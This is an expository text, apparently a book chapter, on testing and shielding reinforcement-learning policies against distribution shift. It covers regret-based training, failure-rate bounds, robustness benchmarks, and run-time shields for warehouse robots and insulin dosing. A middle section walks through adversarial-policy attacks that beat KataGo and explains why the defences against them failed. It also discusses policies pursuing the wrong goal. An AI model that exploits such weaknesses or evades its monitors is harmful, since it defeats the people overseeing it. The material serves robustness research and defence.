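Minimax regret covers only the levels in the set, so it cannot catch the wrong goal if the simulator never moves the dock. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features fixed, and that designers struggle to anticipate which will matter. They suggest keeping several policies that all fit the training data and asking a person when the policies disagree. The robot might then stop and ask as soon as the dock moved, but if it acts only when all the policies agree, it may ask too often to be useful.

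The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin was no longer at the end. The paper presents the result as correct generalization of the goal. Such a method would still need access to the new levels, but nobody would have to score them.

The reward must also be right in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, since designers can specify rewards badly in rare cases. Suppose the simulator rewards the robot for reaching fixed coordinates, and a programmer moves the dock in a few levels but forgets to update the coordinates. In those levels, a robot that drives to the dock gets a reward of 0 when it could have got 1. The adversary picks these levels because their measured regret is high, and training teaches the robot to ignore the dock. Under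 domain randomization, an error in one level in a thousand would have had little effect. Engineers who use regret to find rare levels therefore have to check the reward in the levels they find.

Regret also measures only reward, so training still has to enforce any collision budget separately.

### What a robust agent must know about causes

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone intervenes on one of them.

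Their proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. Suppose driving fast earns 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, while driving slowly earns 0.6 on either. An experimenter wets the floor with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If an untouched floor is dry with probability p, driving fast earns p(1 − q) on average. An optimal robot that knows q switches to driving slowly when that average falls to 0.6. If it switches at q = 0.25, the experimenter can infer from its decisions alone that p = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

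A robot with a regret of up to 0.03 may switch slightly too early or too late, so the same observation shows only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.

Other interventions reveal the direction of causation. Water makes a floor shiny, so a robot may learn to slow down when it sees glare. If someone polishes a dry floor, glare no longer indicates water. To keep its regret low, a robot that knows about the polish must stop slowing down for glare, which shows that its behaviour reflects the fact that water causes glare, not the reverse.

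The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, and it recovers only the part of the environment that affects the agent's utility, the quantity the agent is supposed to maximize. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment, which excludes a robot that chooses its actions step by step. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025. It also notes that such theorems give the agent the task or the change as an input, whereas a real robot usually has to infer a change, such as a wet floor, from its own skidding.

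These results do not show which goal an agent has. Richens and Everitt treat the utility as known and exclude changes to it. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. A robot could therefore use the same knowledge of floors, shelves and brakes to reach either the dock or the end of the usual aisle. Finding an accurate causal model inside its network would not show which of these is its goal, but low regret towards the intended goal even when the dock moves would rule out the aisle.

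## Testing a trained policy before deployment

A training method can be robust on average and still produce a policy that fails. Before deployment, engineers therefore freeze the policy, run it for many episodes and count the failures. They must first define failure, for example as a collision or a trip that does not end at the dock.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the warehouse robot fails with probability p on each trip, independently of the other trips. It then completes 3,000 trips without a failure with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent at p = 0.001 and lower at higher failure rates. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. In general, n trips without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 trips would raise the bound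 to about 0.16 per cent.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high, since a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would fail about ten times a day. To show that the robot fails at most once in a million trips, the engineers need three million trips without a failure. They will probably have to run these trips in a simulator, and then the bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulator.

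Engineers can easily overestimate how many independent trips a test contains. If the 3,000 trips used 30 floor layouts with 100 trips each, and the layout determines whether the robot crashes, the engineers have run only 30 independent trials. They can conclude only that at most about 9.5 per cent of layouts cause a crash.

The calculation also fails if the engineers use the same trips to choose the policy. Suppose 20 candidate policies each fail on 0.15 per cent of trips. Each has about a 1 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trips without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 20 per cent. The final test therefore needs trips that the engineers did not use to choose the policy.

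### When deployment differs from the test

The bound holds for the mixture of floors, loads and layouts in the test. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in testing, Q(x) its probability in deployment and f(x) the probability that the robot fails in it. If no situation becomes more than w times likelier, so that Q(x) ≤ wP(x) for every x, then

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ w Σ P(x) f(x).

The failure rate can therefore grow by a factor of at most w. If w is 20, the bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 2 per cent. The rate grows by the full factor of 20 if the robot fails only in the situations that have become 20 times as common.

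A situation here means everything that happens to the robot during an episode, so small changes in probability at each step can multiply. If a skid becomes 10 per cent more likely at every step, a run of 50 skids becomes about 117 times more likely. When w is 117, the bound is almost 12 per cent.

No finite w is large enough for a situation that never occurs in testing. If the dock was at the end of the same aisle on all 3,000 trips, the lack of misses gives no upper bound on how often the robot will miss a dock somewhere else.

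Engineers can guard against a change in the mixture of conditions by testing each condition separately. They might divide the range of friction into ten bands and run 300 trips in each. If no trip fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1.8 per cent in all ten bands, and so in any mixture of them. This bound is slightly lower than the one for a 20-fold change, takes the same 3,000 trips, and holds even at a site where every floor is in the worst band. Within each band, conditions still have to resemble those in the test.

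### Seventeen robust methods under 273 changes

Benchmarks test many policies under a fixed list of changes. Chen and colleagues tested RobustRLlib's 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones under 273 configurations, each defined by what changes, how it changes and by how much.

The largest part of the benchmark compares 14 of the robust methods with the 6 standard ones under 220 configurations. The tasks include walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. Each method trains a policy on the normal task with its usual procedure, and the benchmark then tests that policy under changes at four levels of severity. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy typically scores 0 and a strong reference policy 100.

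On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level, but only 5.1 points more at the most severe level, where both groups did much worse.

Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the standard algorithms they extend. Three methods that train a generative model of the dynamics on recorded data scored 9.8 points more than the average standard method, but only 2.5 points more than the standard algorithm they extend. The 95 per cent interval for the 2.5-point gain runs from −0.3 to 4.9, so the gain may be zero. Two versions of ATLA, which trains a policy against an attacker that falsifies its observations, also trained for longer than the algorithm they extend, about 5 million steps compared with 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it.

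Chen and colleagues varied one kind of change at a time on a simulated hopper in another 44 configurations. Among methods that learn by interaction, domain randomization did best under changed dynamics, as expected, but also when commands arrived late. ATLA with memory and a penalty on changes of action did best with false observations, which it was designed for, and also with disturbed actions. They warn that this ranking depends on the task and the exact disturbance.

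The last nine configurations include tests of several changes at once. For the hopper, these tests combined altered friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy commands and delays of 8 to 16 milliseconds. The researchers tested only the strongest method that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from recordings. The combination lowered scores more than any single kind of change, and both methods fell below half their normal score. The combination had the same effect on a second task, in which an arm pushes an object.

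Changed dynamics did the most damage on both tasks. The second most harmful change for the hopper was the delay, which alone lowered its score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls if it corrects itself too late. For the arm, it was moving the goal by 25 centimetres, which lowered its score by about a quarter.

An engineer who tests one change at a time will miss such combinations, but testing all of them is rarely possible. Six factors at four levels each give 4,096 combinations, and running 3,000 trips for each would take more than 12 million trips.

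The benchmark is better suited to comparing methods than to approving a policy. In the tests of standard tasks, each method produced five policies, which ran for 20 episodes per configuration. That is too few episodes to give much evidence about rare failures.

Earlier benchmarks gave similar results. Robust-Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues, 2025) disturbs observations, rewards, actions and the environment. Wibowo and colleagues report that it revealed substantial weaknesses across the learning methods tested. Chen and colleagues count four robust algorithms in that benchmark and note that it did not test delays, although it did include altered scenes and combined disturbances. The two benchmarks share authors, so their results are not fully independent. In RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark from another group that changed what a policy sees, such as lighting and camera angle, no method performed best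 across all tasks and kinds of change.

### A high score can hide a broken limit

Chen and colleagues also measured safety separately from performance. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. They changed friction, mass, damping, the arm's control settings or the command delay beyond the ranges used in training. Moving the arm's joints too close to their limits added to a safety cost, which had a budget of 20 per episode.

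In a drawer-opening task, domain randomization and SPiDR, which adds a safety cost wherever randomized simulators disagree, both reached a performance of 99.6 per cent. However, 84 per cent of episodes stayed within the joint-limit budget with SPiDR, while none did with domain randomization. A test that recorded only whether the drawer opened would not have detected this difference.

Domain randomization was trained without a cost limit in this test, so the comparison does not show that it is bad at keeping limits. SPiDR's policies still exceeded the budget in 16 per cent of episodes. Its training limits the average cost, so we should expect some episodes to go over the budget.

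In a test on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the two policies with the highest walking scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action policy, which chooses a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. They trained it further on demonstrations of two robot arms putting a battery into a computer mouse, then changed eight conditions one at a time. At the most severe levels, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred. Blur is more likely than changed gravity in a warehouse, because a camera can easily lose focus. Averaging the results over all eight conditions would therefore make the policy look safer than it is likely to be in use.

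The size of a change in the image was a poor guide to how much it harmed the policy's performance. The blur altered the images by about 13 per cent but did more harm than a brightness change about seven times as large, which had almost no effect. A tester who ranks disturbances by how much they alter the input would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

Two details limit what one can conclude from the figure of 0.33. It measures how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, which may differ from how often they insert the battery. The strongest blur also exceeded the level the researchers had measured on the real robot.

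### Letting an adversary look for failures

Random tests rarely find failures that occur only after a long and unusual series of events. Testers can train a second policy to cause such failures. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained an attacker that falsified a robot's observations. In a shared environment, the second policy can instead be another player that makes only ordinary, permitted moves. Researchers call this kind of player an adversarial policy.

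*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated such opponents in simulated contests between two robots, including a penalty shootout and a fight in a round arena. The policies under attack had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself or its opponent. They still performed below human level, so a lack of skill might have explained their vulnerability.

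That explanation does not work for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

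The attack trains an adversary in these steps:

1. Play the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker must be able to run this network on any position but does not need to see its weights.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

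The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the attack against the protected program, the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

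This second adversary won 97 per cent of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but it was not a practical defence. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. They win because they lead KataGo into positions it misjudges, although they play Go badly.

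### Defences that worked only against known attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. After five months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. If the testers had used only that adversary, they would have declared the weakness repaired. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, for about 1,155 processor-days, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

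Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was retraining on ring positions, which KataGo's developer had continued and extended. For the second, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

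The table gives the reported results, including some from the earlier attacks. The last column compares the total computation used for the adversary with that used for the program it attacked.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
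| KataGo May 2023, retrained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, retrained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, other type of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo May 2024, retrained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

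Wang and colleagues put the share in the first row at 14 per cent, because they estimated that KataGo's training took less compute. The share in the last row looks high only because the transformer had trained for so little time, 563 processor-days. Adapting the existing adversary to beat it took about 400 processor-days.

The other type of attack on the December 2023 version used no ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Retraining on rings did not prevent this.

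The nine-round defence came closest to exhausting the attacks, but searching for new adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games against the unprotected 2022 version. All nine adversaries still attacked rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues describe these differences as subtle to people, who can defend against every variant equally well, but the program did not generalize from one variant to the next.

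Their experiment also shows how a weak search can make a policy look robust. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did rather badly against its target program. The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all the programs from the earlier rounds. The researchers therefore think that the three weak adversaries had got stuck during training and that their target programs were no safer than the last one. Even a successful search gives only an upper limit on the resources an attack needs, since a better attack might need fewer.

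The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a decoder, a network that infers which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining the decoder cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent and lowered the decoder's ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. A newly trained attacker then found a weakness at another point in the decoder's input. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, this cycle is common because most defences respond to specific attacks. A robustness certificate covers every attack within a set bound, but if that bound is on small changes to an observation, the certificate does not cover an opponent's legal moves.

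Testers should train a new adversary after the policy is final, because adversaries that were used in training, or that engineers knew about while improving the policy, only show whether the old weaknesses are still there.

### Why average strength did not help

KataGo's vulnerability may seem surprising. Go is an adversarial game, and in self-play a program should soon lose games through any weakness that a copy of itself can exploit. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

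Real self-play does not have to converge in this way. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third, so a program that keeps learning to beat its latest version can cycle through the same three choices indefinitely. Go has a similar cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. This counts against some researchers' argument that such cycles become rare among very strong players of games like Go.

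Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. When the opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, the program gains little by exploring unusual ones. KataGo may have learned a way to judge whether a group is safe that works in almost all of its own games but fails for large rings. If such rings decide one game in a million, misjudging all of them lowers the average win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so training would do almost nothing to correct the mistake.

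A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' summary of their work, offers another explanation, that the adversary may delay the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to notice. This fits the results for the separately trained adversary in the table, whose win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096. It fits less well with the attacks that still worked at 65,536 visits or more. The transformer was also defeated, so KataGo's type of network is probably not the cause, though a much deeper transformer or another design might still do better.

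Tseng and colleagues propose that a system is robust if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. This standard does not depend on the system's average strength. None of the defended Go programs met it, because amateurs can counter the attacks almost every time. A warehouse robot would fail the standard if it hit a trolley that any careful driver would have avoided, even if its collision rate over a year was lower than a human driver's.

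### How much unlikely opponents matter

An operator might reply that nobody plays like these adversaries. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their work. Anyone trying to play well would avoid the adversaries' moves. Similarly, forklift drivers in a warehouse do not normally study a robot to find out how to make it crash. A failure rate measured in realistic traffic is more useful for judging the risk of ordinary accidents than one contrived collision.

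The reply assumes that people will behave the same way after someone finds the weakness, but in Go they did not. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several other programs. A skilled player could now produce at will a position that had hardly ever arisen before, so w in the earlier bound could be very large.

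Keeping a program private gives only partial protection. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, without further training. These rates are low, but human players using the same idea did much better. An attacker could therefore practise on a public program and then use the method on a private one.

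Whether a policy should have to pass adversarial tests before deployment depends largely on who could gain from its failure. Competitors could gain if a trading program failed, but few people would want a robot in a closed warehouse to crash. For the robot, engineers can use an adversarial search mainly to find situations that their random tests missed. They might train a second policy to drive a simulated forklift within the site's speed limits, and reward that policy when the robot crashes. If it finds a crash, they can estimate how often such a situation arises and run a separate set of random tests on similar situations.

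People also adapt to robots without meaning any harm. Workers may notice that the robot stops whenever a trolley is at the edge of its path, and start leaving trolleys there to keep an aisle clear. These habits form only once the robot is in use, so the traffic recorded for the tests will not include them.

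## Checking actions after deployment

No test before deployment covers everything a policy will meet. Engineers can therefore add a shield, a component that checks actions at run time, just before the machine carries them out. A typical shield repeats these steps:

1. Take the action that the policy proposes, or several likely ones.
2. Use a model of the environment to predict where each action leads.
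3. Allow an action if the prediction stays clear of danger. Otherwise block it, make it less likely or replace it with a safer one.

The shield must predict far enough ahead to intervene while the robot can still avoid a collision. Suppose the warehouse robot is 50 centimetres from a shelf, driving towards it at 2 metres per second, and chooses a new action every tenth of a second. If it keeps going, it will be 30 centimetres from the shelf at the next step. A shield that looks only one step ahead allows this because the robot will not have hit anything yet, but the robot needs 34 centimetres to stop and can no longer avoid the shelf. Looking further ahead solves the problem on dry concrete. On a wet floor, the robot needs about a metre to stop, so a shield that assumes dry concrete will intervene too late however far ahead it looks.

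A shield does not change the policy's weights, so engineers can add one to almost any trained policy. Like a cost limit, a shield can prevent collisions even when the policy pursues the wrong goal, but it does not correct the goal.

### Policies trained on one patient

The most detailed evidence on shields after a change comes from Kwon and colleagues, whose insulin policies often broke their limits on new patients. Every five minutes, these policies recommend an insulin dose and an amount of food. The simulator contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, each in three versions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. This gives nine groups of ten patients. In each group, the researchers used each of eight safe-learning algorithms to train a policy on the first patient, then tested it on the other nine.

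The main measure is time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Seven algorithms kept their training patients in range for 83 to 89 per cent of the time and new patients for 74 to 78 per cent, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, reached only 37 per cent on its training patients, so its result on new patients cannot be used to judge transfer. The researchers aimed for more than 80 per cent, and no algorithm achieved that on new patients.

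In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning "needs test-time safety checks". The experiment supports this for policies trained on a single patient, but it does not show how much of the loss better training could have prevented. Training at only one level of insulin sensitivity does not reward a policy for learning a dose that suits several. Domain randomization over patients would have been the obvious comparison. The policies also had no memory, so they could not estimate a patient's sensitivity from earlier responses to insulin. Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient because data on individuals are scarce in practice.

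Part of the loss may come from differences in how hard patients are to treat, rather than from the change. If the first patient in a group is easier to treat than the other nine, even policies trained separately on each patient would do worse on those nine. Training a policy on each test patient would show how high that patient's time in range could have been.

### A two-hour forecast for each dose

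The shield in this study takes the insulin doses to which the policy gives the highest probability and combines each with every possible meal size. A neural network then forecasts the patient's glucose for the next two hours under each combination. It produces several basic glucose curves and mixes them with weights that it fits to the patient's own recent data. What happens next depends on the current glucose level:

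- At 80 mg/dL or above, the shield penalizes any combination for which the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which lies somewhat under 180.
- Between 60 and 80, it switches the forecasts off. Near the limit, small errors made it recommend food again and again, so the policy acts without this check.
- Below 60, it pushes the policy towards a rescue meal of about 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalizes all insulin, whatever the forecast.

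A penalty lowers an action's probability but does not rule the action out. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the probability, then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the policy gives a dangerous action a probability of 90 per cent, and the shield penalizes no other action, a penalty of 5 reduces this to about 6 per cent and a penalty of 10 to about 0.04 per cent.

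The table shows what the shield changed, averaged over the eight algorithms. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

| Patients | Average gain in time in range | Lowest and highest gain | Algorithms with worse variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 4.5 points | −0.2 and 8.1 | None |
| Type 2, with pump | 7.8 points | 2.0 and 14.2 | Two, by at most 0.5 points |
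| Type 2, without pump | 4.4 points | 0.7 and 11.8 | Three, by 4.4 to 5.5 points |

The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues emphasize come from two algorithms on type 2 patients with pumps. The seven competent algorithms each gained between 2.6 and 9.2 points on average across all three types of patient. Four of them recovered 74 to 88 per cent of what they had lost on new patients, and the other three recovered 22 to 42 per cent.

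Kwon and colleagues attribute the higher variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly, and consider it an acceptable consequence of avoiding dangerous lows. For PPO-Lag, one of the three algorithms, the rate of low-glucose events in patients without pumps fell from 17.4 to 9.4 per cent, while the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent. This looks like an improvement because low glucose is the more urgent danger, but the researchers also cite clinical evidence that large swings contribute to complications even when time in range is good.

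A simpler shield, modelled on features of commercial insulin pumps, used fixed rules instead of forecasts. For instance, it stopped insulin doses when glucose was below 100 and falling. For PPO-Lag on type 1 patients, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 per cent, slightly better than the forecasting shield's 4.0 per cent. But high-glucose events rose from 2.0 to 14.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the forecasting shield, and time in range was lower than with no shield.

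The forecasting shield mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours, so it could do little for PCPO. It also made test runs about 30 to 40 times slower, which hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart but would matter for a robot that must act many times a second.

The shield still added 1.9 to 5.0 points when simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried four penalty sizes and reported the best one for each algorithm.

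### What a margin of 10 guarantees

The shield rejects actions whose forecasts fall below 80 mg/dL although the clinical limit is 70, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL for errors. Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee based on this margin. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high during the next two hours. For an action that the shield allows, the lowest forecast is at least 80, so the lowest true value is at least 70 with the same probability.

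The guarantee applies to each decision separately, and there are 288 five-minute decisions in a day. If α is 1 per cent, up to 2.88 decisions a day may fall outside it on average. These are not necessarily three episodes of low glucose, because the patient can still be safe when a forecast is 15 too high, and because the two-hour forecasts overlap, so a single bad period can affect up to 24 decisions in a row. If the errors always came in such runs, there would be about one bad period every eight days. Using only the rate per decision, the designers would need an α of about 0.017 per cent to be 95 per cent sure of a day without any failure.

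A predictor with a low average error rate can also have a high error rate on dangerous actions. Suppose 2 per cent of proposed actions would cause low glucose, and the predictor misses half of them but makes no other errors. It is wrong about only 1 per cent of all actions, but the shield lets through half of the dangerous ones.

The main difficulty is that the predictor was not accurate enough for the margin. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL, which they had measured on simulated data held back from training. On a separate test set, the average error, apparently also in mg/dL, ranged from 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and was above 10 in five of the nine groups. Fitting the predictor to each patient lowered the error by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with using the same weights for everyone with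 the same type of diabetes.

An average error of this size is incompatible with an α of 1 per cent unless a few very large errors account for most of it. If errors follow a normal distribution and are as often too high as too low, a forecast for a single moment is too high by more than 10 about 16 per cent of the time in the most accurate group and 40 per cent in the least accurate. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a margin of about 23 in the most accurate group and 87 in the least accurate. With a margin of 87 on both sides, the shield would require forecasts to be both above 157 and below 93, so it would reject every action.

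The shield still improved time in range in 22 of 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. A forecast can be 30 too high for every dose and still rank the doses correctly, so the shield can steer the policy towards safer doses without meeting the conditions of its guarantee. A hospital could use the improvement as a reason to run a trial, but should not tell patients that the shield is 99 per cent reliable.

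### Estimating the new dynamics while driving

A shield could also adjust its margin based on its recent errors. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built such a shield for simulated robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity vary between episodes, and the robots cannot observe them. As a robot moves, a predictor fits its weights to the latest transitions, and both the policy and the shield use these weights as a description of the current dynamics.

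If the robot can't reach a hazard in one step, the shield does nothing. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each and calculates how far that state would be from the hazard. Each action's score is this distance minus a margin proportional to Γ, a bound on the prediction error. The shield then picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

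The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets an error limit by ranking past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 per cent, Γ is the 98th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it exceeds Γ at most 2 per cent of the time. An adaptive version changes Γ as new errors arrive.

The researchers prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

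δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the rate at which errors exceed Γ and ε accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. If δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the limit is about 7 per cent of steps. The proof assumes that Γ really does contain the error at the stated rate, and that the distance to danger changes smoothly with the state.

In training, the hidden parameters varied between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. The tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and had more obstacles. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that penalizes actions with high expected cost. The combination balanced reward and safety well on all four kinds of task, even though the competing algorithms were given the true hidden parameters. Some competitors also had few violations, but they earned less reward. The shield and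 the predictor made episodes 5 to 45 per cent slower. All the robots were simulated, and the predictor first needed a million recorded steps.

These policies were trained on varied dynamics, whereas each insulin policy was trained on one patient. The competing algorithms were trained on the same variety of dynamics and still transferred unevenly, so varied training does not always remove the need for a check at run time.

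### Shields built from recorded data

Many shields guarantee safety only with an exact model of the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of recordings. They give each transition probability an interval that contains the true value with high confidence, calculate the worst-case chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, and remove actions for which this chance is too low. The shield limits which actions can be used when computing a new policy, so nobody has to run an unsafe policy to improve it.

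The half-width of each interval is

η = √(log(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of recordings of that action in that state and δ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. For 95 per cent confidence over 50,000 transitions at once, δ is one in a million. With 1,000 recordings of an action, η is about 0.085. A collision that never occurred in those recordings may therefore still have a probability of about 8.5 per cent, and a shield that tolerates 5 per cent would remove the action. About 2,900 recordings without a collision would be enough to allow it.

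On four benchmarks, adding the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when there was little data. The method assumes that engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. It also does not account for risks already taken. If a robot passes ten junctions, each with a shortcut that carries a 5 per cent risk of a crash, a shield with a 5 per cent limit may allow every shortcut, although the total risk is about 40 per cent.

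*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is recalculated as the agent collects data. Suppose the data so far put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. If the shield assumes the worst, it blocks the action and the agent never collects the data that might show it to be acceptable, but if the shield assumes the best, it allows an action that may cause harm.

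### Learning on the job with a fallback

The algorithm SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), handles this dilemma with a second policy that is slow but safe. The learning policy acts only as long as the safe policy could still finish the episode within the cost budget. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would incur afterwards. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over.

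The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, which the program measures by how much several neural networks disagree when they predict the next state. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per trip and the robot has hit nothing so far. In a familiar aisle, the expected number of future collisions might be 0.02 and the penalty 0.03, so the learning policy continues. In an aisle the program has little data on, the penalty might be 0.09, which brings the total to 0.11. That is over the budget, so the robot switches to the safe policy.

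The learning policy trains in the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over. The learning policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more reward itself. As data accumulate, the networks disagree less and the safe policy takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume that the safe policy meets the budget under the real dynamics, that the model's uncertainty range contains those dynamics, and that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change from state to state. Methods such as RAMU and SPiDR could supply the safe policy.

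In five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, it roughly doubled the safe policy's reward over five training runs while staying within the limit. The car experiment is stronger evidence than simulation alone, but the car was returned to a starting position after each episode, and a robot on a continuous shift would not be.

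### When the shield is wrong too

All these methods depend on a model, and the change that makes a policy unsafe can also make the model wrong. Kwon and colleagues say that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate their forecasts. If the inputs to the policy and the predictor don't show that a patient has just eaten, both will produce outputs as if the patient had not.

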